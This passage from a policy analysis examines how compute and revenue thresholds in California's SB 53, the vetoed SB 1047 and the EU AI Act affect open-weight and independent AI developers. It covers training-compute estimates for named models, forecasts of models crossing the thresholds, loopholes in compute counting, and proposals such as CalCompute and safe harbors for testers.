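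This is a real disadvantage, but it comes from the danger the company found, not from a duty it cannot perform. If the tests find nothing dangerous even after determined fine-tuning, the open company's report is as easy to write as the closed one's. The disadvantage is greatest when the results are uncertain, which Brooks thinks is normal at the frontier. A closed company can release a model whose risks are uncertain and withdraw it if something goes wrong. An open company can't withdraw its model, so it has to judge the risks correctly before release.

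Courts may also judge open developers by the practices of closed companies. Brooks complains that the main guidance on reasonable care consists of contested frameworks and customs that closed developers have largely set. The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and a plaintiff might quote them. But negligence law applies to models of every size. A threshold law such as SB 53 may add evidence to a lawsuit, but repealing it would not remove the underlying risk of liability.

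### How steep the cliff is

Brooks published his essay four weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the "cliff" describes that summer's bills better than the laws they became. In California, a start-up that crosses 10^26 operations takes on only the light duties of the lower tier. Crossing $500 million in revenue adds more duties, but these still consist mostly of writing plans, following them and publishing summaries.

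The case that the rules disadvantage open developers is stronger in Europe. An open-source developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations loses its exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time, and it may face a recall request that it cannot fully carry out. The Commission may apply these rules sensibly to open models, but a small company deciding today whether to publish a model just above the threshold cannot know that it will, and this uncertainty matters less to a closed competitor.

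Even where the cliff is real, it may not be what keeps capable models closed. Brooks opens with OpenAI, which released the open model GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta, which delayed its largest Llama model. He reports that both companies publicly cited uncertainty about frontier risks, and he doesn't describe either as blaming a law. He also admits that if progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs, only a few rich firms will be able to build open frontier models, and they may not share them for long. The fourth step of the argument therefore needs separate evidence that rules, rather than money or the companies' own worries, reduce open releases.

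### What the critics would accept

Brooks accepts some regulation of models. He would restrict technology that is designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible purpose. If necessary, he would also let governments require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with official bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document a release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. He calls these obligations "relatively straightforward" and notes that large technology companies have resisted similar ones.

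This goes further than SB 53, which requires large developers in California to describe their use of outside assessors but not to pass an evaluation. Brooks's objection to frontier rules is therefore narrower than his talk of "digital feudalism" suggests. He opposes open-ended liability and licences for release, but mostly accepts testing and disclosure.

In 2023 Howard also accepted that regulators could require developers to explain how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies have to print nutrition labels. Mozilla told a US Senate forum on AI that binding rules should be part of the response. Ng, by contrast, objected to reporting requirements on model developers as such.

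The 2026 letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is a poor fit for weights that nobody can recall, because the model may already be in circulation by the time a harm is demonstrated. Brooks's pre-release evaluations address this problem, which the letter leaves unresolved.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Most of these critics would prefer to regulate what people do with AI. Howard's 2023 essay has a section on regulating usage instead of development, and his 2024 article explains how a law might do it. He distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving someone the weights and code, from deploying it, which means running it as part of a system that people use. ChatGPT is a deployment, and so is a tool that a company uses only internally. He proposed that SB 1047 regulate deployment but not release.

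Suppose a university group fine-tunes a model on medical text and publishes the weights, and a hospital uses them in a tool that suggests diagnoses. Under Howard's scheme, the group would have no duties. The hospital would have to test the whole tool, keep a person in charge of decisions, provide a way to appeal them, and monitor the tool's inputs and outputs. This removes the control problem because the hospital runs the tool and so could perform all of these duties.

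When he wrote the article, Howard believed that SB 1047 was wrong to cover models. He later added a note saying that information from the Assembly's privacy committee had shown him that the original definitions were meant to cover systems, as he wanted. SB 53, by contrast, treats publishing weights as a form of deployment.

The main reply came from the white paper that Howard was criticising. It acknowledged that rules for particular sectors can be valuable, but said they would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. It also argued that new abilities are hard to predict without intensive testing, so a law that did not require enough testing before deployment might not stop dangerous models from reaching the public. The reply is strongest for people who never intend to obey the law. A hospital will follow rules on medical AI, but a terrorist who downloads the same weights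 will not, and the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is unlikely to deter him.

Howard gave two answers. The first was that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. This is true but does not rule out regulating development, because governments often control things that are harmless until misused, such as the ingredients of explosives. His better answer was that society can protect the places where misuse would do damage. If AI helped people make pathogens with benchtop DNA printers, for example, governments could secure the printers, which would be a big job but a smaller one than policing every computer. Brooks similarly lists banks that block transactions and suppliers that control fertiliser and synthetic DNA. But such defences have to be ready before a model's weights are released, and they help less against cyberattacks, because the attacker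 needs little beyond a computer.

Use-based rules might suit independent researchers less well than advocates of those rules assume. Howard's proposal for SB 1047 kept a compute threshold and applied it to the total compute of all the models in a system. Under that definition, a university group that fine-tuned a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and offered it to patients as a chatbot would be running a covered system, even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. The same group would have no duties under SB 53.

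## The case that thresholds spare small developers and can protect them

A university group that fine-tunes a published model has no duties under SB 53, and this is the main reply that defenders of such laws give to critics. The heavy duties fall on a handful of companies with very large training runs and revenues. Defenders add that the laws also give researchers some benefits. Companies must publish safety plans and test results that outsiders could not otherwise see, the law protects employees who report a danger, and SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster. Defenders also expect clear, light rules today to make harsh rules less likely after a future disaster.

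The statutes confirm the claim about who has duties. Nearly a year of SB 53 has produced mixed evidence for the claims about publication, whistleblowers and computing. The claim about future rules is a prediction, and events in California in 2026 have already cast doubt on it.

### The working group's report

Much of the defenders' case comes from a group that Governor Newsom set up in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. He asked three people to advise the state on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft, received more than 60 responses, and then set out its principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which endorsed no bill.

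MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found it surprising that the principles so closely echoed the vetoed bill, because Li had lobbied against it. The two texts do overlap on disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. But Li had not reversed herself, because the group did not propose the shutdown duty she had attacked, or a duty of care over what other people do with a model.

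Senator Wiener's SB 53 was at first largely a whistleblower bill. In July 2025, weeks after the final report, he added requirements for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. He wrote "No liability" at the end of one message about the amendments.

| | Final SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | compute as a first filter, not alone | over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue |
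| Outside testing | yearly audits | third-party evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | none required |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | narrow criteria at first; compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | within 15 days |
| Shutdown | copies the developer controls | not proposed | none |
| Care over others' use | reasonable care | not proposed | none |

Bommasani and colleagues were favorable but cautious about open models. They noted that several kinds of safety research need the deeper inspection that open weights allow, but that criminals may find such models easier to misuse. They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, especially for disclosing how they had built their models. This is only a correlation, and a company can publish weights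 while disclosing nothing else.

Open developers complain that they cannot see who uses their models. In response, the group suggested that sites that host or run models could publish regular figures on downloads and queries, which would show how widely people had adopted a model without asking its developer to monitor users. SB 53 has no such provision. The group left other questions about governing open and closed models for further inquiry.

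### Thresholds the group did not much like

Defenders of SB 53 can cite the report in support of most of the law's contents, but less easily in support of its thresholds. The group advised against using training compute alone. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, developers increasingly use computing power to run models as well as to train them, and training compute doesn't show how many people will use a model. At best, they thought, a compute threshold is an easy-to-apply first filter that picks out developers for a closer look.

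They were even less supportive of thresholds based on company size. Their example was DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became hugely influential. A size test could miss a developer like that and cover a huge firm in another industry that was only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem because a bank with billions in revenue has no duties until it trains a frontier model. The law deliberately allows the first, since a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has only the light duties.

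Whether that is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. The group mainly advised matching the threshold to the law's aim, and it accepted that a revenue or head-count test suits a law meant to protect start-ups. The $500 million condition is therefore good evidence that California spares small developers, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

The group found two other kinds of threshold more promising for safety, one based on how a model performs in tests for dangerous abilities and one based on how widely people use it. But test results arrive only after training, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Both kinds could also be worse for independent researchers. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, regardless of the developer's resources. A university's small model could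 meet a test like that by becoming popular, but would still fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What outsiders can now read

Companies left much undisclosed in the 2024 index, scoring an average of 47 percent for disclosure about risks, 31 percent for measures against them and 15 percent for effects on the wider world. Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies should often disclose to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm from a technology.

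SB 53 follows this advice in part. Anyone can read a large developer's safety framework and transparency reports, but companies may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from the public records law, so researchers cannot request them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents each year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The office must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents.

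Several large companies had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The law mainly makes those frameworks harder to abandon. A large developer can no longer quietly drop its framework or ignore it, and an outsider who compares the company's conduct with its published plan may now find that the company has broken the law, not just a voluntary promise.

How much compulsory disclosure helps researchers depends on what they study. Suppose two large companies both report that their models give an amateur no real help in making a pathogen, and one of them has published its model's weights. A biosecurity group can download that model, repeat the tests and check how fine-tuning changes the results. For the closed model, the group has only the company's summary and what it can learn through the public interface. Disclosure therefore helps people who test closed models most, and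 does little for a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model to use Welsh.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Independent researchers can use the evidence that is made public, but it is not yet clear that they will learn much from it. Europe's experience is a reason for modest hopes, since the AI Accountability Lab rated most of the compulsory training-data summaries there poorly for usefulness.

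### Whistleblowers and outside testers

Whistleblower protection helps outside researchers indirectly, by making company insiders more likely to reveal what outsiders can't see. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. SB 53 narrows that gap by protecting safety staff who report a catastrophic danger and by legally requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

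The protection less clearly covers people who work for a developer without being on its staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions contractors. But experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Their recommendation implies that the law does not cover these groups now. The statute uses the term "covered employee", which fits that reading. An outside evaluator hired for three months to attack a model may therefore have no protection.

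Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a company can ban or threaten to sue an academic who tests its closed model without a contract and embarrasses it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of protection for testing in the public interest like the one that computer-security researchers often get. The working group took up the idea, and it was probably the most useful measure in the report for people who test closed models, but SB 53 contains nothing like it. People who test open weights need this protection less, because they can run the model on their own computers, where no company can cut off their access.

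Professional auditors depend on the companies' goodwill too. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. The governor's experts suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

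### CalCompute has a plan but no money

CalCompute is the part of SB 53 most directly relevant to researchers who lack computing power. The California Legislature described it as a publicly owned and hosted cloud platform, with staff to run it and train its users, housed within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 people from universities, unions, public-interest groups and technical fields would design it, estimate its cost and propose how to choose the projects it supports. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027, after which it dissolves. The section takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for it.

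California has not funded CalCompute, which it left out of its budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). With the Government Operations Agency's approval, an independent group that had been working with the agency then formed a consortium with researchers from seven California universities. Its January report will map the state's existing computing resources and identify who needs more. The report may be useful, but it will not provide computing power for training models.

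Public computing is a weak argument for thresholds, because it would help researchers whether or not the same statute regulated large companies. Researchers do need the help. *What Is CalCompute*, an advocacy page from the UC CalCompute Coalition, puts the cost of training one leading model at $80 million to $100 million and argues that this shuts out universities and nonprofits. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that shares computing, data and models with researchers, shows that public computing can work without placing any duty on frontier developers. It has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

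In November 2026, the governor's experts recommended paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. StateScoop reports that the cluster would let independent researchers test advanced systems and check safety measures. The surcharge might not raise much. If ten companies each paid auditors $5 million a year, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $5 million. At the price assumed earlier, one dollar per 10^18 operations, that buys 5 × 10^24 operations, enough to train almost sixty models like the largest Olmicro but only a twentieth of what a frontier model needs. That would be very useful to an academic group, but it would not give a university as much computing power as Google. SB 53 requires no audits, so the money would depend on companies paying for them voluntarily or on a further law.

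### Light rules now, harsh rules later

The claim that a light law prevents a harsh one rests on a guess that, after a disaster, legislators who know little about AI will want to act quickly and may choose a ban on open weights because it is simple to write. If reporting rules already exist, legislators will know more about what went wrong and have a milder law to amend. Bommasani and colleagues made the related point that early choices about a technology are hard to undo and that lawmakers should make them while they can.

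California's light-touch law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. During the year AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies, and in September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which the governor presented in November. Companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of a model's life. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design new AI. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. These recommendations, which came from the state's own experts less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, are stricter in places than SB 1047.

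This is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Nobody knows what the experts would have proposed without SB 53. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, as the Carnegie Endowment study describes it, a tougher proposal after a bad year may mean the law is working as intended. But in that case SB 53 is a first step, as its critics always feared, and defenders cannot also present it as a way to avoid the next one.

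Open developers have particular reason to read the next bill closely. The experts want companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. If that covers downloaded copies, it would revive the impossible duty that the drafters of SB 1047 spent months removing. The announcement also refers to baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". A press summary may be loosely worded, and a bill would have to define its terms, but standards that literally applied to all companies would remove the threshold that the whole argument for sparing small developers depends on.

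### Whether large laboratories want the rules to keep rivals out

Critics often say that the leading laboratories support regulation because it protects them from competition, a form of regulatory capture. The charge holds against a particular rule only if the laboratories support the rule and it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.

The laboratories have disagreed about these rules. OpenAI, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to have California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared OpenAI a second set of duties. The same month, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future,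 a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Meta started its own fund in California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In Europe, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused.

The charge that frontier-model rules hurt independent researchers fits SB 53 poorly. The law's expensive duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so they fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, while a start-up that trains an equally large model has lighter duties. Anthropic did stand to gain an advantage over other large companies, because it already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and obliged competitors of its size to do the same. That advantage does not harm universities or small open developers.

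The charge is stronger in the dispute over open weights. When Nvidia's letter defending open weights appeared in July 2026, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later did, and Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei denied that he wanted a ban but conceded that one would shield companies like his from competition.

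He did ask for other measures, including compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more advanced one. The crackdown would protect Anthropic's investment in its own models, but it could also unintentionally affect small laboratories, which often train on text that a stronger model generated. That would depend largely on where a law drew the line between an industrial operation and a research project.

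Opponents of restrictions have just as much money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes what several of them stand to gain or lose. Nvidia wants new customers for its chips as OpenAI and Anthropic try to rely on it less. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, gets cheaper models and more control over them. OpenAI may have worried less about open weights than about officials deciding which models it could sell. A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Investors such as a16z own shares in start-ups that release open models or build on them.

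Whether a law keeps rivals out depends on which developers it covers and how much they must spend to comply, and both can be estimated without knowing anyone's motives. A closed laboratory may back a sound rule because it hurts a competitor, and a chip maker may be right about open weights while profiting greatly from them.

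## Who crosses the thresholds, and who will

By the middle of 2025, about a dozen companies had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, and only a few models had passed 10^26. No university or nonprofit laboratory was near either figure. Independent researchers therefore have a wide margin below the American threshold, a narrower one below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and almost none below 10^23, where the EU's basic duties begin. These margins will change as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, unless lawmakers move the thresholds too.

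### Operations and dollars

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

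6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one of 10^26 operations. A researcher who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens uses 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9, or about 5 × 10^19 operations. She could do this two million times before reaching the American threshold.

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It then does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. At the same rate, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^23 cost about $140,000. This is $1.39 per 10^18 operations, compared with $1 in the earlier examples. If the real rental price is half as high, these costs halve too.

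| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 | $67 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | $41,000 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | $340,000 |
| AliceAI 80B-A3B | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | $450,000 |
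| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | $750,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million |

The parameter and token counts for the smaller models come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), and those for Kimi K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025). The costs cover only the final training run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts.

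Some of the figures are so low because they are for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger LLM-jp-4 model has almost four times as many parameters as the smaller one, but it took less than half the compute to train because only 3.8 billion of them are active at a time. If the AliceAI model used all 80 billion of its parameters for every token, its training would have taken about 8.7 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Both LLM-jp-4 models still took more than 10^23 operations to train, so a research project can reach the EU's basic tier for a few hundred thousand dollars.

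A second method estimates training compute from the hardware used. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model developed as part of a South Korean government project, with about 70 days of training planned on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 3.1 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The B200 is a newer and faster chip. If it does 10^15 useful operations a second, the total is 3.1 × 10^24 operations, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. Each chip would have had to sustain more than three times that rate for the model to reach 10^25.

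### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025. They come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed that level. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which uses Epoch's data, reports only about 20 such models at the end of 2024, and none above 10^26.

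Two models on the newer list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26, though Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative. Several others, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate but may also be above 10^26.

Developers have published the weights of at least four models on the list: Llama 3.1 405B (the largest of the four), Grok-2, Mistral Large 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. The list does not mark which models are open-weight.

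Many of the figures are rough. If a company does not disclose enough to calculate training compute, Epoch may infer it from benchmark scores. When the institute tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Developers know their own figures and don't need such estimates to comply. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed model has crossed a threshold, while anyone can calculate the compute of an open model with a published token count.

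Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The median forecast assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030.

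The forecast counts training runs rather than developers. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. One company can account for several models, so 200 models could come from far fewer companies.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, three to nine times Epoch's count. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 in May 2025, and fewer than half of them met its criteria for notability.

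If Epoch's growth rate held, the largest training run would reach about 10^28 operations by early 2027, two years after Grok-3. A model at California's threshold would then have used a hundredth as much compute as the largest one, and would hardly be a frontier model. However, companies may not keep enlarging their training runs that fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Companies also use a lot of compute on experiments to find better methods before committing to a long run.

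### Whether an open-weight model has passed 10^26

Probably none has. The strongest candidate among recent releases is Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose launch in July 2026 raised talk of a crackdown in Washington. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Without the number of training tokens, one can only calculate how many it would have needed:

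10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^14, or 160 trillion tokens

Moonshot AI, which developed K3, had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens a year earlier. Training K3 on the same number would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Reaching it would have taken 16 trillion tokens, and later training counts too, so K3 very likely crossed the threshold.

Post-training is also the main reason for doubt about whether K3 reached 10^26 operations. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations, it would have needed another 7.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and other post-training, or 75 percent of the total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) cited industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to grow. Moonshot certainly did a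 lot of post-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine "teacher" models whose skills the company combined into one, and 51.2 million isolated environments for training and testing, but a 75 percent share would still be a big jump.

The other large open models are further from 10^26. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and would need 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23.6 billion and would need about 700 trillion tokens. It would need 71 trillion to reach 10^25.

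A company could also publish the weights of an older closed model. If xAI did so with Grok-3, researchers would immediately have an open-weight model well above the American threshold.

### Cheaper chips

Guido Appenzeller, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that any fixed number in a law is "just a time bomb". He says chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years, so a hobbyist with a single chip will eventually be able to cross the threshold.

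Appenzeller's hobbyist may well cross the EU's basic threshold before long, but not California's. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip would need about 7,900 years to do the 10^26 operations in California's threshold. A thousandfold gain in ten years means that speed doubles every year, and at that rate it would take thirteen years before one chip could finish the job in a year. That is optimistic, since chip makers got part of the past gain by using less precise arithmetic, which they can't do indefinitely. For the EU's 10^23, the figure Appenzeller uses as his example, one chip needs only about eight years today and would need about one year after three more doublings.

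Most organisations are limited by money rather than the number of chips, and the price of computing falls more slowly than chip speed rises because faster chips cost more. If the price per operation halves every two years, an organisation that spends the same amount on every training run would cross the thresholds after roughly the following times.

| Budget for one run | Operations it buys today | Crosses 10^23 | Crosses 10^25 | Crosses 10^26 |
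|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | in 1 year | in 14 years | in 21 years |
| $1 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | already | in 8 years | in 14 years |
| $10 million | 7.2 × 10^24 | already | in 1 year | in 8 years |
| $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | already | already | in 1 year |

The fear of drift is therefore premature for a university department under American law, but reasonable for a nonprofit or national project that can spend $10 million on one model. The EU's systemic-risk duties would reach such an organisation in about a year, even if its budget doesn't grow. If prices fell faster, all these dates would come sooner.

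Appenzeller also mentions small teams of doctoral students who raise more than $100 million. A single run costing $100 million would fall a little short of 10^26 operations, and such a team could not realistically spend that much on one run because it also has to pay for experiments. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), published by a16z, estimates that up to 90 percent of a model's true development cost comes before the final run. At 90 percent, the team would have $10 million for the final run, enough for 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold too.

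### Better methods

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's new design and training recipe made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. With a gain of that size, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 4 × 10^25. After two more such gains, it would take 6.4 × 10^24, which is below even the European systemic-risk threshold. The 2.5 is the company's own figure, and later gains may not match it.

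As chips get cheaper, the 10^26-operation threshold will cover developers with less money than lawmakers had in mind. Better training methods will also let developers stay below it while building models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. A nonprofit using old methods might cross the threshold with a mediocre model in the same year that a start-up stays below it with an excellent one. Raising the threshold would help the nonprofit but exempt more models like the start-up's, and lowering it would do the reverse.

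Better methods and falling prices both reduce what many independent researchers need to spend. If methods become 2.5 times as efficient in each of the next two years, a group that only wants to reproduce DeepSeek-V3 will need 5.3 × 10^23 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^24. If the price of computing also halves, the cost will drop from $4.6 million to about $370,000. The group's training run will then be less than a hundredth of the American threshold, down from a thirtieth. Only organisations that keep spending as much as they can to build the best possible model will move closer to the threshold.

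Developers can also often get better results from a trained model by letting it spend longer on inference, the computation that produces an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, released in September 2024. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, for about $1.4 million, might then match a 10^26 model on some tasks. But whoever runs the model pays for the extra compute on every answer, so an answer that normally costs one cent would cost between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but a criminal who needs to find only one flaw in a bank's software could easily afford it. Anyone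 who downloads an open-weight model can add inference compute in this way, and thresholds based on the developer's training compute don't count it.

### Closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but close the gaps in them. One gap is distillation and similar ways of reusing a model, which can save up to about 90 percent of the compute. They recommend that regulators account for this saving when calculating a model's compute. Another is model expansion, in which a developer saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute by enlarging a trained model instead of starting again. They also found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. They suggested counting fine-tuning compute above 15 percent, but California has since settled the question by counting all of it.

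These corrections could hurt the small developers whom thresholds are supposed to spare. Small laboratories use distillation heavily because they can't afford to start from scratch. If a regulator multiplied the compute of distilled models by ten, a nonprofit that used distillation in a run of 9 × 10^24 operations would legally count as having used 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold and nine times the European one. A correction that applied only when a developer reused its own larger model would catch deliberate avoidance without counting another developer's work against small laboratories.

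### Five triggers, six developers

Compute is only one possible trigger, and for some developers the choice of trigger matters more than the exact compute threshold. The next table applies five triggers separately to the same six developers. The capability trigger covers any model that scores close to the best models in tests.

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Firm spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Close to the best models in tests |
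|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group that fine-tunes Kimi K3 for $87 | no | no | yes, if the university is large | no | yes |
| Nonprofit with a run of 9 × 10^24 | no | no | no | no | probably not |
| Start-up with excellent methods, a run of 4 × 10^25 and $20 million in revenue | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Start-up with a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and $20 million in revenue | yes | yes | no | perhaps | probably |
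| Bank that trains no large models | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A training-cost trigger currently covers mostly the same developers as a compute trigger, but it avoids the hobbyist problem because reaching it takes more computing as computing gets cheaper. Its weakness is that it's hard to decide which costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that when DeepSeek made a small model by fine-tuning a Llama model on reasoning examples from R1, the final run cost under $1,000, while all the research behind both companies' models cost close to $1 billion. They also ask whether a developer that spends $10 million fine-tuning someone else's $40 million model has spent $10 million or $50 million. A statute can settle this by counting only the cost of the developer's own computing for the final model, as SB 1047 broadly did. A trigger that counted all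 research would be far stricter. If 90 percent of the cost comes before the final run, a company would reach $100 million in total with a final run of only $10 million.

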